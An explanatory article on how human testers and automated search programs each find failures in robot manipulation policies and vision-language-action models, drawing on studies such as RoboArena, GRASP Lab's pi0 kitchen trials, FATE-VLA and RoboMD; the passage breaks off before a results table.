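# What human testers and automated search each find wrong with robot manipulation policies

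## What is tested, and how people and programs look for failures

A manipulation policy is a learned controller for a robot arm. It turns camera images and other readings, such as joint angles, into motions of the arm and its gripper. Engineers usually train a policy by imitation. A person steers the arm through a task many times by remote control, and a neural network learns to reproduce those motions from the accompanying images. In use, the network runs in a loop, commonly at 10 to 50 cycles a second, according to *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025). Nobody writes rules for where to grip or how high to lift, so engineers can't find the policy's weak points by reading its code. They have to run the policy and see where it fails.

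A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a manipulation policy built on a vision-language model, a large network that already relates images to text. It takes both images and a written instruction as input. *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (2024) writes this as $a = \pi(o, c)$, where the policy $\pi$ receives observations $o$ and an instruction $c$ and returns an action $a$. The design is intended to let the robot use general knowledge of language, so that one trained on "Turn off the light" also obeys "Shut off the LED light". Plenty of manipulation policies have no language input. For example, a controller that only pushes a plug into a socket can fail by missing the socket but not by misreading an instruction.

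A rollout is one attempt by the policy at a task, from the starting scene to success, failure or timeout. The success check is the rule or judge that decides whether the rollout counts as a failure. Zhang and colleagues require the arm in one of their simulated tasks to lift a cube at least three centimetres and hold it for at least a second. A simulator tracks where every object is, so a program can apply such a rule automatically. With a real robot, a person has to check the result, or an engineer has to add sensors or a trained classifier.

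A failure class is a group of failed rollouts with the same kind of cause. Suppose a policy always drops a bottle that stands at one spot. A program could move the bottle a millimetre at a time and log a hundred failed rollouts around that spot, but the engineers would learn of only one weakness. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026), an automated search method for VLAs, therefore measures the variety of failures as well as their number.

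### A session with a human tester

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spreads testing over several universities. The tester may wheel the robot to a new place and put whatever objects seem interesting in front of it, then writes the instruction in ordinary words. A central server picks two policies at random and hides their names. The tester runs them one after the other from closely matched starting scenes, each until it finishes the task or runs out of time.

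The protocol does not specify the task. *Evaluating π₀ in the Wild*, a 2025 write-up by the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab on a publicly released VLA, calls its testing a "vibe check", a term borrowed from people who try out chatbots by talking to them about whatever comes to mind. The testers made up tasks in a kitchen, moved the cameras, rearranged the objects and tried to think of cases that would make the policy fail.

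While the arm moves, the tester watches and can intervene. The Pennsylvania group, for example, covered a camera partway through a trial. *HARP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that work around active people, distinguishes between a person who helps with the task, one who interrupts it and one who is merely present. An improvising tester can also time a disturbance to the robot's movements, such as by sliding the bowl away just as the gripper arrives above it, and can choose the next trial based on a hunch about the last one.

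Atreya and colleagues then ask the tester for a progress score from 0 to 100, a preference between the two policies and an explanation in their own words. Observers can disagree about whether a trial succeeded. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe a robot that poured ice into a sink as asked, hesitated above the table and tipped the cup over while putting it down. Of the three authors watching, two judged the trial a failure and one a success. They recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write the success criteria beforehand and that somebody else do the judging. They also want the tester to answer a list of yes-or-no questions during the trial, such as whether the robot collided with anything.

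The last step is to write down what happened. A note such as "took hold of the cap, cap came off" includes a guess at the cause, and whoever later sorts the failures into classes will rely heavily on it.

### An automated search loop

Engineers often call automated search red-teaming, which means deliberately looking for inputs or conditions that make a system fail. The term comes from the military, where a team plays the enemy to find weaknesses in a plan (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025, *Predictive Red Teaming*). People can red-team a robot too, but in an automated search a program proposes test conditions, runs or predicts the rollout, and uses the result to propose the next ones.

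An engineer first chooses the search space, which is the set of things the program can change. A human tester's search space is limited to what is in the room and what comes to mind. Kanwal and colleagues let their program vary which of seven objects lies on the table, where it lies and how it is turned. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) vary the shape of the object itself, which the program stretches and dents by moving selected points on its surface. *Embodied Red Teaming* varies the wording of the instruction. In *RoboMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) vary the look of the scene. One of their examples turns the table black, dims the light to half and then changes the size of the table.

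The engineer also has to rule out unfair tests, since a program rewarded for every failure can propose a bottle too wide for any gripper. Goel and colleagues restrict the search to physically plausible shapes. The instruction search is limited to tasks that are possible in the scene and within the robot's training.

The loop can then start. One of the two algorithms in *FATE-VLA* runs as follows. At first the program has no results to learn from, so it draws a batch of random scenes and picks the one least like anything it has already run. It executes the policy in that scene and applies the success check: did the gripper grasp the object and lift it? It files the scene with its outcome. As soon as the file holds at least one success and one failure, the program trains a small statistical model on it, which estimates the chance that the policy will fail in a scene nobody has run yet. From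 then on it draws candidates partly from the neighbourhood of earlier failures and gives each a score,

$$\text{score} = \alpha \, p_{\text{fail}} + (1 - \alpha)\, d,$$

where $p_{\text{fail}}$ is the estimated chance of failure and $d$ is the distance, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, from the nearest scene already run. The scene with the highest score goes next, its outcome joins the file, and the program retrains the model. The weight $\alpha$ grows with each test until it reaches 0.85. Early on, then, the program spreads its tests out, and later it concentrates on the places where it expects trouble while keeping some preference for novelty.

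The search over shapes follows the same cycle with a different method. The program generates many deformed versions of the original object at once, measures how often the policy succeeds on each in simulation, keeps the versions with the lowest success rates, and alters those a little further. It reports a shape on which the policy fails often from many starting positions, not just in one unlucky rollout.

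Some programs avoid running most of the rollouts. Majumdar and colleagues edit photographs of the robot's workspace, adding a person by the table or changing the light, and predict how much performance will drop from how unusual the edited photographs are in the policy's internal encoding of images. Sagar and colleagues use a limited set of rollouts with known outcomes to build a learned map of conditions, then train their search program on that map.

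People mostly test on hardware and programs mostly search in simulation, but this split is only a convention. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a real robot that runs its own trials with almost no human attention, using a second policy to reset the scene. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) moves the target or drops an obstacle into the scene during a simulated rollout, which one might have thought required a person. Any difference between what people and programs find could therefore come from who chose the test, where the robot ran, or who judged the outcome.

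### Five classes of failure

For example, a tester might tell a robot to "place the bottle in the bowl", which is similar to an instruction the Pennsylvania testers used. The table holds a plastic water bottle, a bowl, a mug and a bottle of soy sauce left there by mistake. The tester means the water bottle, and has added "water" where needed to make that clear.

A semantic confusion occurs when the policy acts on the wrong object or misinterprets the instruction, even if the motion is flawless. For example, the arm mistakenly puts the soy sauce in the bowl, or the water bottle beside it. *HARP-Bench* has a similar label, "intent", for a robot that selects the wrong object or ignores a person's cue.

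In an affordance error, the policy picks the right object but handles it in a way that cannot work. An affordance is a use that an object's build permits, such as pulling on a handle. Here the gripper tries to lift the water bottle by its loose cap, and the cap comes off. Pulling on a drawer's flat front panel instead of its handle would be the same kind of error.

A recovery breakdown is a failure to continue after a slip, an interruption or the policy's own mistake. For example, the gripper closes just short of the bottle, and the arm then moves to the bowl and opens the empty gripper over it, as if the grasp had succeeded. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes this pattern with a black bowl and a plate. A person could cause a similar failure by moving the bowl while the arm is carrying the bottle to it, if the arm then released the bottle over bare table.

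A geometric edge case is a failure confined to a small range of shapes, positions or viewpoints. For example, a policy might succeed everywhere on the table except in a strip near the left edge, where the wrist has to turn further than usual. Or it might pick up every bottle except one with a slightly steeper shoulder, which makes the fingers slide up and off.

A force edge case is also confined to a small range of mass, friction or contact force. The policy handles the bottle when it is empty or half full, but the same grip lets it slip when it is full to the brim. If the plastic is opaque, the full bottle looks just like the empty one. As GRASP Lab note, a policy that works from images alone has no sense of touch, so it can't feel the difference.

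Semantic confusions, affordance errors and recovery breakdowns are defined by what the robot did, while the two kinds of edge case are defined by where the failure lies among the possible conditions. A single rollout cannot show that a failure is an edge case, because someone also has to run the neighbouring cases and find that they succeed.

One episode can correctly belong to two classes. Suppose the arm grips the full bottle, the bottle slips out at once, and the empty gripper continues to the bowl. The drop is a force edge case if the gripper can hold lighter bottles, and the empty gripper's movement to the bowl is a recovery breakdown. A tester watching would probably write down the movement, because it looks absurd, while a program that varied the bottle's mass would report a threshold in grams. Published schemes classify such episodes by different rules, which makes their counts hard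 to compare. Zhang and colleagues label each failed trial by its earliest error, while Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, label it by its dominant cause. Yu and Qiu also count an attempt to carry an object after a failed grasp as a semantic failure, reasoning that the policy has the state of the scene wrong.

### The claim and three views of it

The common claim is that human testers and automated search find different things. On this view, people find semantic confusions, affordance errors and recovery breakdowns, because they know what an instruction means, what bottles are for and when to nudge the table; automated search finds narrow geometric and force edge cases, because it can try thousands of nearly identical scenes. The claim combines passing remarks by researchers. If it is true, a laboratory that uses only one method will miss whole classes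 of failure, however long it tests.

Some argue for relying mainly on people to test real robots, because people can choose freely what to try and simulators are limited. Atreya and colleagues call simulators an imperfect replica of the real world and say the range of tasks they support is often too narrow.

Other researchers favour automated search in simulation. Sagar and colleagues argue that physical trials are slow, expensive and sometimes unsafe, and that nobody knows in advance which variations to test. Goel and colleagues worry that an engineer who picks by hand which parts of a shape to deform will miss counterintuitive failures. Majumdar and colleagues observe that using only people to red-team language models limited the range of problems they could discover.

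The remaining view is that what the searcher can change matters more than whether a person or a program is searching. A program that only moves one bottle around an otherwise empty table cannot reveal that a policy confuses two bottles, and one that only rewrites instructions can reveal little besides problems with language. Goel and colleagues come close to this view when they criticise one earlier tool because its fixed list of error types limits what it can discover, and another because it varies the language but not the physical object.

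Researchers who hold these views mostly state them as motivation for building a new tool, and they have not argued them against one another. Their experiments don't test the views against one another either. Atreya and colleagues compare their distributed human testing with conventional centralised testing, and Kanwal and colleagues compare their search with random and diversity-driven sampling.

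## The case for people testing on real robots

People who favour human testing point out that a VLA accepts any sentence as an instruction, so nobody can list its tasks in advance, and a benchmark with one or two dozen fixed tasks covers very few of them. Atreya and colleagues let evaluators ask for whatever they liked, and the instructions included uncapping, unplugging, finding and dusting. They also expect the tasks to keep pace with the policies, because once every policy can put a block in a bowl, evaluators can ask for something harder without anyone redesigning the test.

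People also notice behaviour that no success check covers. When told to push a cup in one RoboArena comparison, both policies picked it up instead and put it down on the table. Then one returned to its starting pose, while the other kept grabbing the cup. The evaluator gave them equal progress scores but preferred the one that stopped. In another comparison, both policies closed a drawer most of the way, but one broke off halfway to go after some plastic food. In 11% of the comparisons, the evaluator's preference did not match the progress scores, so even a graded score leaves out a fair amount of what a person sees.

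Tests on a real robot can also reveal physical problems that a simulator leaves out. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany, that had to push the contents of a plastic bag down into a cardboard box. The hook of an Ethernet cable caught on the instruction manual in the same bag, which kept the robot from pushing the parts in. An engineer could simulate that snag, but probably only after seeing it happen. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider physical trials essential because sensors, calibration, appearance and contact physics all differ between a simulator and a robot.

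### Three hundred trials in a kitchen

The fullest published example of people improvising tests of a policy comes from GRASP Lab in Pennsylvania. The lab tested π₀-FAST-DROID, a version of the company Physical Intelligence's π₀ that was trained further on DROID, a large set of demonstrations on one standard robot arm. The testers put the arm in a kitchen with one camera at its side and another on its wrist, did no calibration, and ran more than 300 trials. On average, the policy got 42.3% of the way through a task. It completed 24% of the pick-and-place trials, 28.5% of those with doors, drawers and lids, and 19.4% of those with cloth or paper. With coffee machines, it averaged 8% progress.

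Their clearest result came from rewording an instruction. The arm faced a toy toilet with its lid up. When told "Close the toilet", it wandered about without finding its target and never succeeded. When told "Close the white lid of the toilet", it succeeded every time. The group do not give the number of trials, but the contrast is still informative because the toy and the required motion were the same in both cases. The policy was able to close the lid but failed to connect an ordinary description of the task with the object in front of it.

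When the instruction was "Pour water into the pot", the arm tended to pick up the pot instead of the water bottle, and it succeeded in 20% of trials. The policy could not find groceries by brand name, so the testers identified them by colour instead. When given a string of random letters, it picked up marker pens. The group connect this with DROID, where pens make up about a sixth of the objects. The success rate was 58.3% for "Place the can into the red tray" and zero for "Place the can into the tray", but the testers also varied the trays and positions in that series, so the missing adjective may not fully explain the difference.

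When told to "open the drawer", the robot reached the handle, took hold of it and stopped. GRASP Lab attribute this to the policy's lack of memory, since it picks each motion from the current camera images alone. In most training images of a gripper on a handle, the robot is still. The policy always chooses the most common motion for the current image, so it keeps the arm still. The image then doesn't change, and the policy makes the same choice again. Physical Intelligence suggested adding some randomness, so that the policy occasionally takes its second choice and starts to pull. GRASP Lab pass on this suggestion without claiming to have tested it.

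Freezing has two other possible causes. The language part of the policy is small and can get stuck on an unfamiliar instruction. A software fault also sometimes makes the policy produce output of the wrong shape, which the control program cannot convert into a motion, so it holds the arm still until the next cycle. All three causes look the same to someone watching the arm. Human testers are well placed to notice a freeze nobody had thought to test for, but they need logs or a further experiment to find the cause.

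The testers did run a few small experiments of that kind. In one, the policy had to pick up a pink object and put it in a bowl, with four trials for each condition. With both cameras clear, it succeeded in all four. When someone covered the side camera partway through, it succeeded in two. With the wrist camera covered throughout, it froze and never succeeded. With both cameras covered at the start and uncovered partway through, the arm moved chaotically at first but completed the task in three of the four trials. Four trials are too few to distinguish a 50% success rate from 75%. The wrist camera result is stronger evidence, because if covering that camera made no difference, four successes and four failures would split perfectly between the two conditions only about once in 35 experiments.

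In another experiment, the testers hid a toy pineapple and ran 12 trials for each hiding place. The policy retrieved it from among three boxes in 8 trials and from inside a drawer in 3. It never retrieved the pineapple from under a cloth, which it had to lift or pull aside first.

The findings so far fit the common claim quite well, but the same testers also found failures of geometry and force, which the claim assigns to automated search. When told to put a plastic bottle into a pink bowl, the arm never lifted the bottle high enough and always ran into the bowl. Adding "up 10cm" to the instruction did not help. The group attributes this to the policy working from plain images, which give it no accurate measure of the distance between the gripper and its surroundings. When told to touch a person's index finger, the arm found the right finger but gripped it too hard. It held heavier objects,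 such as the plastic bottle, too weakly. It could make a pouring motion with toys and empty containers but made no progress with a teapot full of water, although the group suspects that the gripper could not have held that teapot firmly under any policy.

It is unclear whether any of these failures is an edge case, because the testers did not try bowls with progressively lower rims. The problem with height seems broad from their description, since the arm also had trouble with other containers and with the top of a coffee machine. The kitchen trials show that people find geometric and force failures when these are large enough to turn up within a few attempts.

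The results on recovery are also mixed. The policy pulled several times at one drawer until it was fully open, and it usually resumed its task once the testers uncovered the cameras. GRASP Lab attributes these recoveries to the same lack of memory that it blames for the frozen drawer. A policy that reacts only to the current image can resume the task as soon as the image is usable again, whatever went wrong a moment earlier.

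The group say they ran their trials to satisfy their own curiosity, not to evaluate the policy comprehensively. They looked closely at wording and blocked views, and found weaknesses in both. They might have found different failures if they had owned a set of weights and a force gauge. Their results show that this policy has certain failures, but the share of each kind mostly reflects what the testers felt like trying.

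### Blind comparisons at seven universities

RoboArena had many more people test the same policy. Evaluators at seven academic institutions, including the University of Pennsylvania, ran 612 blind pairwise comparisons of seven policies on DROID robots. After each comparison, they also ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 rollouts.

Atreya and colleagues computed a reference ranking from the average progress over all of those rollouts. A ranking based on the blind pairs alone came closer to it than a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 rollouts per policy. This is their main evidence that letting evaluators choose the tasks gives a more accurate assessment of a general-purpose policy. The comparison favours RoboArena, though, because the pairs and the reference ranking come from the same tasks and the same evaluators. An engineer also can't learn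 from a ranking how the policies fail, only which one is better.

To identify a policy's strengths and weaknesses, the project relies on the evaluators' written comments, but there are too many to read comfortably. One language model sorts the tasks into types and describes each scene from its opening images. Another uses these descriptions, along with the evaluators' preferences and comments, to summarize how the policy did well or badly, citing particular rollouts so that readers can check the videos.

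The summary for π₀-FAST-DROID lists several semantic confusions. The policy put tape on the wrong plate, mistook objects for others of similar colour or shape, and moved when told to do absolutely nothing. In one trial it was told to hit a robot with a marker, but it picked up the robot instead. About as much of the summary covers physical failures. The policy had difficulty inserting a coffee filter holder into a grinder and stacking small cubes. It could not keep an eraser pressed against a board, and it gripped a bottle cap but did not open the bottle. It often froze after one failed attempt, or carried an object to the right place and never let go. It performed worse in dim light. Across all seven policies, Atreya and colleagues list weaknesses in precise alignment, multi-step reasoning, recognising an object's class or colour, and handling tools and cloth.

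This list should be read with caution because the summary gives no counts, so a reader can't tell whether the policy chose the wrong object in five rollouts or fifty. The summary lists retrying after a missed grasp as a strength and freezing after one as a weakness. Both may well have happened, but without counts there is no way to tell which was typical. The language model was also asked for common failure modes and given three examples: freezing in mid-task, grabbing the wrong item and failing passive commands. All three appear in the summary. Evaluators presumably did report them, since the model had to cite rollouts, but the examples may have given them more prominence than they deserved.

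Atreya and colleagues checked parts of the procedure. The sorting of tasks matched a human expert's about 95% of the time, and most claims that the policy did better or worse than its rivals on some type of task matched the actual win rates. These checks did not cover the individual weaknesses, so readers have to verify those from the videos.

Testers in both RoboArena and the kitchen trials reported freezing, trouble with precise placement and some confusion over instructions. The two sets of findings are not quite independent, since several of the Pennsylvania testers also worked as RoboArena evaluators. Atreya and colleagues note that it is hard to change one condition at a time when evaluators choose every scene freely. This matters for edge cases, because a comment such as "missed the cup" comes with no similar trials in which the cup stood two centimetres further left.

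### What newer policies do

π₀ dates from 2024, which makes it an early model of its kind. The most recent large test is RoboColosseum, from November 2026. Nguyen and colleagues hired up to 30 full-time operators and ran 5,699 blind comparisons in 41 days at 124 sites, including offices, libraries, parks, homes and food courts. They tested five newer VLAs, among them π₀.₅, the successor to π₀. They also tested three general-purpose AI models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, which operated the robots through a software interface.

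On tasks that the evaluators made up on the spot, no system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six categories, from picking and placing to using tools. Success fell from 30.7% on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty to 0.4% on those they rated 9 or 10. Comparing these figures with the 24% from the Pennsylvania kitchen doesn't show that robots have got worse, because the robots, rooms and tasks were all different and nobody ran π₀ alongside the newer systems.

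The same policies can do very well on a task they have practised. In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues gave each VLA 100 demonstrations of a task and then ran it 25 times. π₀.₅ averaged 84% over five tasks on the Franka arm and 93.6% over five tasks on a two-armed robot. On the Franka, it ranked last of the five VLAs on improvised tasks but first after this extra training. No policy completed any of the five tasks for a humanoid robot, even with the demonstrations. The gap between practised and improvised tasks is probably the study's most useful finding in support of human testers, because a laboratory that tested π₀.₅ only on the tasks it had trained for would have greatly overrated it.

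RoboColosseum provides much less evidence about the types of failure. Each comparison used a different task, so the study has no repeated trials of one task under two wordings and cannot show whether a newer policy would still need the hint about the white lid. It also does not divide failures into semantic and physical ones, but for two of the practised tasks it records the first requirement that each failed rollout missed. When the task was to close a laptop, a policy called G0.5 began to lower the lid in all 25 rollouts but got it halfway down in only one. Another policy, MolmoAct2, almost closed the lid in 24 and finished in seven. π₀.₅ almost closed it every time and finished in 17. None of these patterns has to do with understanding the word "laptop", but an engineer would want to know about all three.

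### Whether semantic failures dominate the counts

Three hardware studies from 2025 and 2026 count failures by type, providing a rough check on the idea that human testers mainly find semantic problems.

Yu and Qiu tested four policies on the SO-101, a low-cost tabletop arm. (SO-101 Bench, which pairs simulated episodes with real ones, is a different study.) They gave each policy 100 demonstrations of each of four tasks: moving a pen, putting a pink block on a plate while removing the other blocks, packing snacks into a box, and inserting a pen into a holder. They ran 20 trials per policy and task, 320 in all. They count unstable grasps and movements repeated without progress as execution-related failures, and average the two rates. Their semantic category contains only "state mismatch", such as carrying on after a missed grasp.

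| Policy | Successful trials (of 80) | Execution failures, share of failed trials | "Semantic" failures, share of failed trials | Recoveries from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 27 | 93% | 98% | 2 of 31 (6.45%) |
| SmolVLA | 26 | 94% | 70% | 1 of 31 (3.23%) |
| Wall-X | 41 | 100% | 62% | 8 of 39 (20.51%) |
| π₀.₅ | 45 | 91% | 46% | 8 of 26 (30.77%) |

Execution failures are above 90% for every policy. The semantic share varies far more and is lowest for π₀.₅, the policy with the most successes. It exceeds the execution share only for ACT, which is surprising because Zhang and colleagues describe ACT as a small imitation-learning policy that works from vision alone and takes no instructions. Its state mismatches therefore cannot come from misreading an instruction, and carrying on after a missed grasp counts here as a recovery breakdown.

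The recovery rates support the same conclusion. ACT and SmolVLA rarely recovered after something went wrong. The difference between their rates, 6.45% and 3.23%, is a single recovery, which is too little to show which of the two is better. Wall-X and π₀.₅ recovered more often but still failed to recover in most cases.

The shares in the table overlap. Yu and Qiu write that each failed trial receives one main cause, but the published percentages for ACT add up to about 300%, so most of its failed trials must have several labels. In the snack-packing task, every failed trial of every policy has the three main labels, unstable grasp, repetition and state mismatch. These counts show that grasping trouble was nearly always present, but not that it caused the failures.

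The choice of task and robot also favoured execution failures. Yu and Qiu first considered ordering their tasks by how much understanding each required, but a policy can sometimes pass such a test through learned habits of movement without understanding the instruction, so they chose tasks that test execution instead. The SO-101 also has imprecise motors and loose joints, which make a clean grasp harder for any policy. Even so, the block-sorting task did require the policy to pick out a colour, and no policy succeeded in more than 10% of trials. All 18 of π₀.₅'s failures on that task involved an unstable grasp, and five also involved a state mismatch.

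Zhang and colleagues ran ACT, π₀ and two other VLAs on household tasks with a two-armed robot and on some simulated block tasks, then replayed recordings of the failed trials to find where each first went wrong. Of 180 annotated failures, 32% began with a bad approach or grasp, 18% with a badly timed or misplaced release, and 15% with a gradual drift off course. Another 10% were failures to follow the instruction. In one of these, the robot was told "put sponge in pot" and started washing a dish. Gaps in language understanding made up a further 6%. The labels do not overlap, so these two language-related categories together account for about one failure in six.

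The real share could be somewhat different. The 180 cases mix hardware with simulation and are only a fraction of the failures in the study. With unfamiliar objects alone, the four policies failed in about 650 of 800 trials. The earliest visible error is also not always the root cause. In the simulated tasks, π₀ picked up a blue cube about 75% of the time when told only to do that, but only about 35% of the time when told to put the blue cube on the red one, even though both tasks start with the same movement. Someone reviewing the recording might well record the failure as a missed grasp, although the longer instruction had evidently made the grasp worse.

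The factory study comes closest to ordinary use. Zhu and colleagues trained π₀.₅ on 2,535 demonstrations of one job. The robot had to take a transparent bag of accessories from a pile, put it into the free space in a cardboard box, and press everything down so the box would close flat. In the final evaluation, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product in 65% of the failed episodes. The robot picked up several bags at once in 23%, did not get the bag fully into the box in 15%, and grasped badly or not at all in 15%. An episode can count in more than one category. The percentages are consistent with as few as 13 failures in each of the two trials. If there were that few, one episode would shift a trial's figure by almost eight points.

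Nobody at the factory varied the instruction, so the robot had no chance to misread one. Some failures still involved recognition. The policy could not tell where one transparent bag ended and the next began, and it overlooked small parts under the manual. Zhu and colleagues attribute a large share of the failures to cameras with a poor view of the objects. Another reviewer could reasonably classify these recognition failures as either semantic confusion or geometric failure.

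Semantic confusions do not dominate in any of the three counts. Affordance errors are harder to assess because none of the schemes has a category for them, though they are probably recorded under other names. Zhang and colleagues show a gripper closing on the fabric of a bag instead of the zip and classify it as a grasp error. The factory robot sometimes gripped the part of the bag with the accessories inside, which the study lists under poor grasps. Such cases are near misses rather than affordance errors if the policy was aiming for the right spot, but that is difficult to tell from a video.

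### Trying to break a policy and measuring it

All six studies relied on people and real robots, but only the Pennsylvania testers set out to make a policy fail. The others aimed to measure performance fairly. In the three counting studies, engineers fixed the tasks beforehand and used policies they had trained for those tasks. People still judged the results, but they could not improvise, and improvisation was the main reason to expect them to find unusual failures. The low share of semantic confusions in the counts is therefore weak evidence against the common claim, because a robot that has practised one instruction a hundred times is unlikely to misunderstand it. The mix of failures also depends on which policy is tested, as the differences among the four policies tested on the SO-101 show.

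RoboArena and RoboColosseum lie in between, because their evaluators invent tasks freely but both projects are designed to rank policies. For each comparison, RoboArena gives evaluators one credit to spend on testing their own policies, which rewards finishing comparisons rather than finding failures. RoboColosseum asks for feasible tasks, and its program selects the next pair of systems based on how uncertain their relative ranking is. Both projects require evaluators to test two policies under matching conditions. If the first policy fails in an interesting way, the evaluator can't follow up by, say, moving a bowl, because the second policy still needs the original scene.

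Real hardware also makes people cautious. Before a new policy enters RoboArena, a specially trained evaluator runs it in a test environment, ready to step in if it is about to damage the robot. For safety, operators in RoboColosseum stopped one policy after a single attempt at a drawer task and another after nine attempts with a microwave, and entered zeros for the trials they did not run. These decisions were sensible, but they left the least data where a policy behaved most dangerously.

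Most direct evidence of what people find when they try to break a policy therefore comes from one group's tests of one early model. The testers found semantic confusions, including one that a list of tasks would probably not have included, as well as failures of height and grip. Their evidence on disturbances is weaker because it rests largely on covered cameras and four trials per condition, and the SO-101 recovery rates concern mistakes the policies made without anyone interfering.

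Three hundred trials also provide little data on any one task when the testers keep changing it. The Pennsylvania group would have needed a set of bowls that differed only in height, and perhaps twenty trials with each, to learn how high a rim the arm can clear while holding a bottle. Somebody would also have had to put the bottle back after every trial.

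## The case for automated search in simulation

In a simulator, a program can reset the scene, lower the rim of the bowl by a millimetre and start the next trial without human help. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) reports running 30,000 simulated pick-and-place trials in under 14 hours on a single workstation, whereas RoboColosseum's operators needed 41 days for about 11,400 real ones.

Running many trials helps most when failures are rare and clustered. Kanwal and colleagues argue that they are, and that a tester who samples scenes at random may therefore underestimate the risk. If a policy fails only in one region covering 1% of the possible scenes, twenty random trials have only an 18% chance of including a scene from that region, and a single failure is easy to dismiss as bad luck. A program that stores every result can test more scenes near the failure to find out how far the weakness extends.

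A policy may handle a dark table and dim light separately but fail when they occur together. Even with only two values each, 25 settings give about 34 million combinations, and a person testing in a kitchen will try a few dozen.

Researchers who favour search also distrust people's judgement about where to look for failures. Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), who introduced RoboMD in *From Mystery to Mastery*, argue that engineers' rules of thumb are laborious and tend to miss important failures. Goel and colleagues make the same complaint about shapes. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* that VLAs with near-perfect scores on standard tasks often fail after changes irrelevant to the task, such as a shifted camera or a tinted table. A person has little reason to expect these failures, because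 the objects and their positions are the same.

Failures in simulation also don't damage equipment. In Kim's tests, a VLA called SmolVLA hit the table or an obstacle in 66 of 68 scenes. On a real robot, an operator would have stopped it after the first few collisions, as RoboColosseum's operators did with two policies, and the remaining scenes would have gone untested.

### Ranking the changes that engineers suspect

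RoboMD uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty for each, and gradually learns to choose those that bring higher rewards. Here each action changes the scene, and the program receives a reward when the manipulation policy fails.

The engineers first list possible changes. For the cube-lifting task there are 21: four cube colours, four table colours, three cube sizes, two table sizes, four robot colours and four kinds of lighting. They run the manipulation policy under such changes and record the outcomes. They then train a network to turn an image of the scene and a short description of the change into 512 numbers, which work like coordinates on a map. Training moves scenes with the same outcome closer together and scenes with different outcomes farther apart, so failures end up in some regions and successes in others.

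The search agent starts from an image of the scene and picks a point on this map. The program finds the listed change nearest that point, applies it and runs the manipulation policy. If the policy fails, the agent receives a fixed reward and the scene resets. If the policy succeeds, the agent receives a penalty that grows with the length of the rollout, then tries another change. After enough rounds, the agent picks harmful changes more often than harmless ones. Sagar and colleagues use these preferences to rank the changes by risk. Because similar changes lie near each other on the map, the agent can also rank a change it never tried in training, such as a black table.

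To test the ranking, Sagar and colleagues assembled 500 pairs of rollouts, each with one success and one failure. RoboMD ranked 82.3% of the pairs correctly on the cube-lifting task and 80.7% on average over three tasks, where guessing would give 50%. They compared it with two other reinforcement-learning algorithms, two small image-recognition networks and several vision-language models that compared videos of the rollouts, but not with human testers. The better of the two other reinforcement-learning algorithms averaged 75%. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best of the vision-language models on cube lifting without worked examples, at 59%.

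Sagar and colleagues say RoboMD identified 23.3% more failures on cube lifting than Gemini 1.5 Pro did. That figure equals the gap between 82.3 and 59.0, so it appears to be a percentage-point difference in ranking accuracy rather than a count of additional failures. Gemini 1.5 Pro also dates from 2024, so the comparison is a poor guide to what current vision-language models could do. On changes outside the training list, RoboMD's accuracy in simulation ranged from 61% to 80%, depending on the task.

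The evidence that the ranking helps with repair is stronger. Sagar and colleagues retrained the cube-lifting policy on the failures that RoboMD ranked highest, and its accuracy rose from 67.9% to 92.8%. Retraining on an equally large dataset built from three failures chosen without the ranking raised it to only 75.4%. Retraining on all the known failures, with about seven times as much data, raised it to 85.5%.

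RoboMD is weaker evidence that people overlook failures. According to Sagar and colleagues, the list of changes can come from past failures and from engineers' "know-how and apprehensions". Somebody already suspected that the colour of the table might matter. The engineers lacked a way to tell which of their suspicions applied to a given policy. The results varied between policies, with RoboMD counting six failure modes for one older policy and only one for π₀.

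### Whether failures are sparse and clustered

Kanwal and colleagues tested their search, FATE-VLA, on one of the simplest tasks, picking up the only object on a table. The object was one of seven, including a drinks can, a spoon and a sponge. They chose this task because earlier studies had found the models best at it, which should make failures harder to find. Each search method ran 200 scenes on each of four VLAs, and the team repeated everything ten times.

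One of their two algorithms uses the score $\alpha \, p_{\text{fail}} + (1 - \alpha)\, d$, which weighs the estimated chance of failure against novelty. Until it reaches its cap of 0.85, the weight $\alpha$ equals the number of the current test divided by the total. Suppose the program has to choose between two scenes. In scene A, a sponge lies close to a spot where the arm has already dropped one, so $p_{\text{fail}} = 0.8$ and $d = 0.1$. In scene B, a spoon lies in a corner that the program has hardly explored, so $p_{\text{fail}} = 0.4$ and $d = 0.9$. At test 40 of 200, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the scores are

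$$A: \; 0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.24, \qquad B: \; 0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.80.$$

The program runs the spoon. At test 160, $\alpha$ is 0.8 and the same two scenes score

$$A: \; 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.66, \qquad B: \; 0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.50.$$

Now it runs the sponge. With these numbers the preference switches at test 134, when $\alpha$ passes two thirds.

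The other algorithm uses the two quantities separately. It sorts the candidate scenes from least to most familiar and runs the first one predicted to fail. If none are predicted to fail, it runs the least familiar one. In the versions shown below, the predictor for both algorithms is a random forest, which combines the estimates of 150 decision trees. The baselines were random sampling and a method that spreads its tests out but has no predictor. The table gives the median percentage of scenes in which each VLA failed.

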